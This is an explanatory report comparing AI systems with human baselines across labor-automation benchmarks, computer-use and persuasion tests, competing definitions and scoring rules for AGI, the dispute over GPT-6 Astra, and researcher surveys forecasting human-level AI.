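The last three results, from mid-2026, appear in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. With 240 projects, the 95% margin of error on Fable 5's rate is about 4.6 points, so its true rate on projects like these is probably between 11% and 20%.

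Better models account for only part of the rise, because newer agents also had more resources. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, early agents could spend up to $30 per project. Newer ones had a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. This is a sensible way to test what current systems can do, but it makes the early and late scores harder to compare.

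Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts. Most of this difference probably comes from how rarely the AI succeeded. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of projects at random, they would still agree on about 95%. The agreement rate will be more informative when models pass a larger share of the projects.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until the judge's overall pass rate on four older models matched the evaluators', then used it on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI judge may therefore be adequate for a ranking such as GDPval-AA but badly wrong about how many deliverables a client would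 accept.

One project shows how an AI judge can go wrong. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right software, which AI systems still do poorly.

### Automatic checks and worker ratings

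*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids human judges by using work that software can check. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The test has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, and all but about 150 are private. Many tasks combine a strict condition with a quality score. For example, an agent that writes instructions for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would hit something, however accurate the finished part would be.

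OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had the best overall result on the public tasks, with full marks on 24.0%. Claude Fable 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code, got full marks on 22.0%. Sun and colleagues divide the tasks into three tiers of difficulty:

| Tier | Tasks | Full marks (Codex with GPT-5.5) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
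| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

No agent passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier, a pass rate of 2.6%. That tier consists of tasks on which most agents scored zero, so the low pass rate partly reflects how the researchers sorted the tasks.

As with SWE-bench, the finished projects show that people can do the work, but they don't provide a human baseline. Another architect or accountant might also fail by making a reasonable choice that the checks reject. The 24.0% therefore can't show how far the agent is behind a typical professional.

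*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler design. Researchers at the FutureTech group of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started from the US Department of Labor's task descriptions and kept those on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They tested models on 6,648 of these tasks and wrote up to two concrete examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. Workers with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them, giving over 60,000 ratings in total.

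| Pass mark | Share of answers that passed |
|---|---|
| 7: usable without edits, minimally sufficient | 60.0% |
| 8: as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9: better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

These figures pool all 41 models, including small and old ones. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the success rate of the best models available at the time rose from about 60% to over 70% at the lowest pass mark, on tasks that take people an hour and a half. If that pace continued, the rate would reach 88–97% by 2030, but Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

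The raters saw no worker's answer alongside the model's, so they compared it with what they imagined an average worker would write. Some answers written by people would also be rated below "average" on the same prompts. Without ratings of those answers, the 49.7% can't be read as the share of tasks on which AI matches people.

### Why the results differ

Results for the same model differ greatly across the four tests. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but automated 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

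| Test | Time for people | What the AI receives | Who judges | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | About 7 hours on average | Detailed request and files | Experts in the occupation, blind | Expert doesn't prefer the professional's work |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours on average | Client's brief and files | Trained evaluators who know which work is human | As good as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it |
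| Agents' Last Exam | Often days or weeks | Task description, files and software | Mostly automatic checks | Full marks |
| MIT study | Mostly 1 to 10 hours | Self-contained text prompt | Experienced workers | Usable without edits |

Task length explains less of the gap than one might expect. In the MIT study, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people lowers the success rate from 60% to about 53%. At that rate, going from tasks of an hour and a half to the Remote Labor Index's average of 28.9 hours would lower it to about 51%, still far above Fable 5's 15.8%. Within the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on long projects than on short ones, so the Center for AI Safety does not calculate time horizons, which depend on longer tasks being harder. On GDPval, however, models do worse on longer tasks, with the highest win rates on those under two hours.

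The kind of work probably matters more. The MIT study asked for text of at most 700 words, which is what language models do best. Many freelance projects require 3D, video or drawing software and several files that fit together. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the early failures it analysed and missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, with some projects in both groups. About a third of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam call for graphical software, but agents often tried to do them with short programs instead. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures they classified to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach.

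Models also score higher when the prompt gives more context. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result, and GPT-5 did worse. Employees often have to work out such details themselves. The MIT prompts also contained everything the model needed, and all four tests exclude most work that depends on talking to other people.

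In the MIT study, the same answers passed 60% or 27% of the time depending on the pass mark, so the choice of mark alone can change the conclusion. The human deliverables in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also set a demanding standard. GDPval's deliverables went through several rounds of review, and the Remote Labor Index used projects that freelancers had completed successfully and chosen to sell. If a second freelancer did each project, some of that work would also fall short, so a typical professional would score below 100%.

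In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Epoch AI analysts Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not mean AI can take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. GPT-5.4's result supports their caution. Experts seldom preferred the professional's work to the model's, but someone had already decided what work to do, collected the files and written a precise request.

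### Operating a computer

OSWorld tests software skills. It gives a model a desktop computer and a request, such as changing a setting or moving figures from an email into a spreadsheet. A program then checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OSWorld has 369 tasks.

In 2024, OSWorld reported a human baseline of 72.4%, or 267 of its 369 tasks. The baseline comes from computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. The median task took them about two minutes. The best model at the time completed 12%.

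Models passed the baseline in early 2026. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March. Both leads are smaller than the baseline's margin of error, which is about 4.6 points. The model scores also come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test released in 2025, while the human score comes from the original. Some tasks that students failed in 2024 may have been faulty. The results show that models had matched capable students using unfamiliar programs. An office worker who uses these programs every day would probably score higher than the students.

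*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version of OSWorld, with 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. It reports that an agent needs more than 250 steps for an average task, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and that most tasks involve at least two applications or services. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes.

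Astra's 72.6% is almost the same as the students' 72.4%, but the tasks are different, so it doesn't mean that Astra has reached human level on the new test. The 1.6 hours is a working time and doesn't measure how often people succeed. Scores from different developers may not be comparable either. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results with and without partial credit for unfinished tasks. Its agent can also type commands to the operating system, whereas most official baselines only click and type in windows.

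### Persuasion measured by its effect

Researchers can measure persuasion without an expert judge by checking whether the audience changes its mind or gives money. The UK AI Security Institute and researchers at the University of Oxford did this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than every group of experts they faced: professional canvassers, debaters from world championships and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament.

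The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, practised for hours, and could earn bonuses of £1,000. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to the charity Save the Children. This partly answers the objection that people may say they agree without meaning it.

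The advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. Coached experts could match the AI when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. As with speed limits in StarCraft, whether to apply these limits depends on the claim being tested. The unrestricted result is the relevant one for predicting which side would win more votes or donations online. The restricted result shows that the AI did not choose its words better than a coached expert when both had the same space.

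Comparing AI with tournament winners sets a higher standard than most tests in this field, because the winners had already beaten other people at the same task. This is close to a best-human threshold for persuading strangers by text. The experiments did not test persuasion by voice or in person. Debaters and canvassers usually work in those settings, where tone and appearance matter.

### Research graded by the original authors

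AI agents have done much worse at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues tested them in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work.

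The agents did all the engineering, such as writing code and running experiments, without human help, but made no substantial progress towards answering either question. The authors rejected both resulting papers. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

The original authors, who served as judges, knew the problem better than any outside reviewer, and because their papers were unpublished, an agent could not have found the answer online. But the authors also knew which approach had worked for them and might have undervalued a different one. The test covered only two papers, and Kirgis and colleagues describe their results as early evidence.

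These failures don't contradict Opus 5.5's success against specialists in TasteVal. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, and the TasteVal tasks gave participants a score to improve, whereas these agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The agents' study also had no human baseline. A second team of researchers given the same question might not have produced an acceptable paper in six days either, and the original authors presumably had much longer.

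## Definitions that cover many domains at once

Models that beat specialists at choosing experiments can still fail to produce an acceptable research paper. To judge a general-purpose system as a whole, evaluators have to decide which abilities count, how good the system must be at each, and how to combine the results. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ on these points, so a system can meet one definition but not another.

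### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must both be capable across many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing every step.

The charter's wording leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, working hours or pay. It also doesn't exclude physical work. Epoch AI estimates that people could do about 34% of work tasks remotely. If every task counts equally, a system that beat people at all virtual tasks would still be well short of most work.

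METR's *AGI*, a briefing on definitions, avoids this problem by leaving out physical work. It defines AGI as a system that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months. This definition covers fewer jobs than the charter's but sets a higher standard for each.

METR also lists definitions based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in the world economy. These are easier to check, but they don't measure ability. *A Definition of AGI* objects that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. A very capable system would also earn nothing if its developer gave it away.

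### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that rates a system's performance separately from its breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and METR's briefing describe five levels of performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Comparable to an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
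| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A narrow system has to reach a level only in its own field, while a general one has to reach it across most non-physical tasks. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are rated as narrow virtuosos. That rating is cautious, since both beat a world-class champion, but it is reasonable because a short match proves little.

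The same language model can appear in two places on the grid, depending on the range of tasks considered. The version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* lists the leading language models of the time as competent narrow AI for short essays and simple coding. Across most tasks, the same generation of models reached only "Emerging AGI". Calling a model "competent" therefore means little unless the range of tasks is also given.

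The grid has only two categories of breadth, so a system that is competent at 45% of tasks gets the same label, "narrow", as a program that only plays chess. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this and propose five levels of breadth instead.

### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as a well-educated adult's. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists derived this theory from a century of test results, and most modern intelligence tests follow it. An AI can earn up to 10 percentage points in each of ten domains, and a total of 100% means AGI.

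| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each domain consists of smaller tests. The speed domain has ten, worth one point each. GPT-5 passed the reading, writing and simple arithmetic tests but got no points for the other seven, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Long-term memory storage covers what a system retains from earlier experience. For example, a tester might show a model a draft novel and ask the next day how it ends.

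Developers can partly make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it all the relevant text again each time. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

The percentages make the human threshold look more exact than it is. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, so many well-educated adults would probably score lower. The paper also describes tasks and gives examples rather than providing a fixed set of questions. This protects against contamination, but two graders could give the same model different total scores.

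### DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework from Google DeepMind that relies on measured human scores. The framework covers ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

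Burnell and colleagues would give the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the AI system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). For each faculty, the system's result is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. A system might be at the 95th percentile in reasoning and the 20th in learning, and the framework reports these results separately instead of combining them into one score.

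The paper illustrates the method with three invented systems and gives no results for real ones. Good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including metacognition, attention and learning. Researchers would also have to combine several tests into one score for each faculty. Memory, for example, covers storing and retrieving information. If most memory tests measured retrieval, a system that stores nothing new could still beat the median person, although the separate tests of learning might reveal the problem.

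The two ten-part schemes also treat speed differently. Speed makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

### Above the median in everything

One of the hypothetical systems scores above the human median in all ten faculties, which few people would do.

If the ten faculties were independent, so that a person's reasoning score did not predict their memory score, half of people would be above the median in any given faculty, a quarter in any given two, and (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, in all ten. A typical person would be above the median in about five.

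Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, cites the consistent finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. If this correlation were perfect, each person would rank at the same percentile in all ten faculties, and half of people would be above the median in all of them.

The real figure lies between these extremes. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, 1 person in 11 is above the median in all ten faculties. This is because each of a person's scores can be written as a random number specific to that faculty minus a random number shared by all ten, with all eleven numbers drawn from the same distribution. The person is above the median in every faculty only when the shared number is the smallest of the eleven.

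| Correlation between faculties | Above the median in all ten | Above the 99th percentile in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 person in 1,024 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |

If the correlation between each pair of faculties is 0.5, a system at the median in all ten would outperform only 1 person in 11 in every faculty. The other ten people would each beat it in at least one. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above all ten medians as matching at least 50% of the sample, which is true for each faculty separately but not for all ten together.

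Another hypothetical system reaches the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. In a sample of 1,000 people, about ten would beat it in any given faculty, but probably nobody would match it in every faculty.

### Averages and minimums

A total such as GPT-5's 57% is an average, so a strength in one domain can make up for a gap in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. Its speed adds 9 points to the total, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* itself warns that a system could reach 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, and recommends publishing the individual domain scores along with the total.

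A minimum rule prevents strong results in some areas from hiding weak results in others. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and takes the system's worst result in each. The system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family passes that family's threshold.

A minimum rule, however, is sensitive to chance and to the number of tests. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of passing each test, and its failures are independent. It would pass ten tests in a row 60% of the time, but fifty in a row only 8% of the time. A competent person would have the same difficulty, so a fair rule has to allow for errors and give people all of the tests too.

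Fourati suggests a range of rules between the average and the minimum. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

M = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. M approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score when p is extremely negative. Fourati's own measure averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1.

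| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

The 58% comes from slightly different domain scores for GPT-5. The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zero scores. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If the replacement were 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%. Fourati's measure is also sensitive to this choice because it includes the geometric mean and means close to it.

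The same improvement can also raise the score by different amounts under each rule. Fourati considers a future model that matches GPT-5 except that its long-term memory storage score rises from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average would rise by 3 points, to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

The appropriate rule depends on what the system is for. If it has to run a project alone for months, its weakest essential ability may decide whether it succeeds, so a minimum is more informative. Its gaps matter much less to an employer who can give it only the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people.

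### One person or a panel of specialists

A definition also has to specify whether AI is compared with one person or with a different specialist in each field. *A Definition of AGI* uses one person and explicitly rejects a "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know. The levels of AGI use "skilled adults", who may be different people for each task. If these adults are the people who do the task for a living, a competent AGI must match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting and the median lawyer at law, which no single person could do.

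The choice of comparison group can matter more than the percentile. Suppose 1 adult in 200 is a lawyer, and every lawyer knows more law than any non-lawyer. The median lawyer then knows more law than 99.75% of adults. On a test of legal knowledge, a "competent" threshold set at the median of skilled adults would therefore be higher than the 99th percentile of all adults.

The expert baseline for MMLU represents a similar imaginary panel of specialists. Companies employ specialists in many fields, so a panel is the better comparison for predicting whether AI could replace a company's whole staff, but comparing AI with one person is enough to judge whether it has the breadth of a human mind.

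### Jagged profiles

AI systems are strong in some domains and weak in others because their abilities don't rise and fall together as people's tend to. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero in long-term memory storage. Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier but did acceptable work on only 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

GPT-6 Astra's results vary widely too. Business Standard reports 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores alone don't show that the model's abilities are jagged relative to people's, because the tests differ in difficulty. A specialist might score 20% on ExploitBench and 95% on AutomationBench, or the reverse.

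*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists several areas where people keep an advantage, including staying reliable over long tasks, solving unfamiliar problems and knowing when they are wrong. Some of its evidence is already out of date. For unfamiliar problems, it cites the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, on which leading models scored below 5% when it was released in 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95%.

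Another of their examples is about how systems learn, which a high test score doesn't change. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on thousands of times as many. This difference matters a great deal for a definition based on learning efficiency, such as ARC Prize's, but not for one that counts only what a finished system can do.

Jagged profiles also make it risky to infer an untested ability from a tested one. A person at the 99th percentile in mathematics is unlikely to be at the bottom in memory, but GPT-5 showed both extremes.

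### Composite indices

A composite index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Two widely used ones are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Both are useful for following progress, but neither has a score that marks human-level performance.

Epoch AI's index estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. It assumes that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

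1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. This lets Epoch AI compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests, much as common opponents link chess players' Elo ratings.

As with Elo ratings, only the differences between the numbers matter. A ten-point rise shows that models have improved, but not whether they have overtaken people, because the scale is based only on models' scores.

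The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to such a scale, but it had few human scores, and its first attempt ranked average people above specialists. A single number works fairly well for models because they tend to improve at many things together. *A Definition of AGI* cites research that links many of their capabilities closely to the computing power used in training. People's strengths follow a different pattern, so no single point on the models' scale describes them well.

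The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Adding a human baseline would require human scores on every component, but some, such as Humanity's Last Exam, have no measured human score. Even with those scores, the baseline would depend on whether one person took all the tests or a different specialist took each one. Index scores can also fall without any change in the models when Artificial Analysis replaces an old test with a harder one.

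Two models with the same index can also have different strengths, because improving only at coding may raise the index as much as improving slightly at everything.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model.

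OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials, according to Business Standard. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

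Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus objects that Huang gave neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, shared a ten-point definition and judged that Astra met only one or two of the points. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI, despite its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one of two harnesses.

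The parties were applying different tests, and the evidence about Astra is incomplete for most of them:

| Definition | What Astra would have to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with little supervision | Strong results in several fields, but no test covers most work |
| Levels of AGI, "competent" | Match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Few tests compare it with skilled adults |
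| *A Definition of AGI* | Score 100% across ten domains | The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, with 57% |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Very efficient at ARC-AGI-3's games, untested on most other skills |
| Marcus's ten points | Meet all ten | One or two, by his count |

Brockman's claim has only partial support under the definition in OpenAI's own charter. Astra can operate a computer and complete long tasks with less supervision than earlier models, which is relevant to the definition's autonomy requirement. But it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most work, unless people would also do badly on that test. The definition also covers physical work, which Astra can't do.

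Before Astra's launch, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a similar claim in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Psychometric definitions and those based on learning efficiency did not, and economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so his ratings need independent checks. The finding is still plausible, because "many tasks" is a much weaker condition than "most work" or "all ten domains".

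Aguilera Briones also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who certifies that a system meets it, and what they stand to gain. Even if a company's definition is sound, its interest in the verdict is a good reason to have someone else apply the test, especially when the company can also choose when to announce the result.

### Whether people are the right reference point

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject all of these definitions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human intelligence isn't general. In their view, evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and people think they are general because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is excellent at chess by human standards but poor compared with a computer.

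Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. They consider brains general because a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

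This answer is a strong objection to the claim that people can learn anything, but it matters less for setting a threshold. A definition can use human abilities as its standard without assuming that they cover every possible problem. Burnell and colleagues, for instance, accept that AI systems may have cognitive processes that people lack, and that some human cognitive processes may be irrelevant to machines.

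Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem, and add that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating on fewer tasks. Chess supports the second point, since specialised engines still far outplay general-purpose language models. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including countless arbitrary ones that nobody wants to solve, so it doesn't rule out one system that beats people at every useful task.

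One proposed alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also do useful things that people can't. The proposed measure is how quickly the system learns new tasks. This removes the need to test every skill separately and gives credit for abilities that a profile of human abilities would miss. However, someone would still have to decide which tasks are important, and showing that a system exceeds humans at them still requires a human baseline.

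## Surveys and forecasting questions that fix a threshold in advance

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra began after OpenAI had announced the model, so everyone could choose a definition already knowing the result. Surveys and forecasting questions avoid this problem by fixing a threshold years ahead. Someone writes resolution criteria, the conditions under which an event counts as having happened, and other people estimate when it will happen. Their estimates depend on the wording of the criteria as well as on how fast they expect AI to improve.

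### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks about two thresholds. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when people could build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers do. AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers would adopt. Both thresholds include physical work, so a system that beat people at every virtual task but not at physical work would meet neither.

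*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2023 survey turned 2,778 researchers' answers into dates. Each respondent's answers gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's date. If three people give HLMI an 80%, a 60% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2050, although two of the three think it will probably arrive sooner.

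| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap between the two columns is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet in 2023 the date for occupations was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but the two sets of questions differed. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before researchers answered the labour question, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last that machines took over. Thinking of a hard case may have led them to give later dates.

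The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that HLMI would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years to cover the remaining distance.

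AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and uses the median respondent instead of the average, which gives a 50% date of 2073. It also finds that the HLMI question, which gives an earlier date than the question about occupations, has been reported far more widely.

The newest figures come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found its sample. The respondents also hadn't seen any model released in 2025 or 2026, so the 2042 date is a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

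### How the narrow milestones turned out

The surveys also ask about narrow tasks, some of which AI systems have since attempted. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers estimated dates for 32 milestones. Six of them show how the forecasts compare with events:

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | About 2025 | Agent57 beat the human baseline on the standard 57 games in 2020 |
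| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, but did not play from video |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | About 2034 | No known success |
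| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | About 2024 | AlphaCode matched the median contest entrant in 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US university mathematics contest | About 2050 | AI systems tied with the best students at the school olympiad in 2026 |

The forecasts for Atari and Python were a few years too late. The Putnam forecast was probably more than 20 years too late, judging by the olympiad, which is a different contest. These errors alone do not show that the researchers forecast badly, because a 50% date means the event is as likely to come earlier as later, and six milestones are too few to tell whether about half came early. But the Putnam error is large, and it concerns a task that people find very difficult.

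The wording leaves several outcomes open to dispute. "All Atari games" could mean the 57 that researchers normally use or the several hundred that companies published. The World Series of Poker has thousands of entrants, so even its strongest player rarely wins. It is therefore unclear what result would show that a system plays "well enough to win", and Pluribus never entered. The Python milestone describes a system that works from a specification and a few examples, but a language model's training data usually includes many copies of standard programs such as sorting routines.

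The Go milestone is the clearest example of how wording changes the result. It tests how efficiently a system learns, so the victories of AlphaGo and its successors do not count. Those systems became superhuman by playing millions of games against themselves, far more than a professional plays in a lifetime.

AI Impacts also defines "feasible" broadly, counting any task that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do within a year, whether or not it chooses to. A laboratory could perhaps train a program to play StarCraft from video today, in which case that milestone is already feasible, although nobody has demonstrated it. One system's failure at a task doesn't show that every leading laboratory would fail to build a system that could do it.

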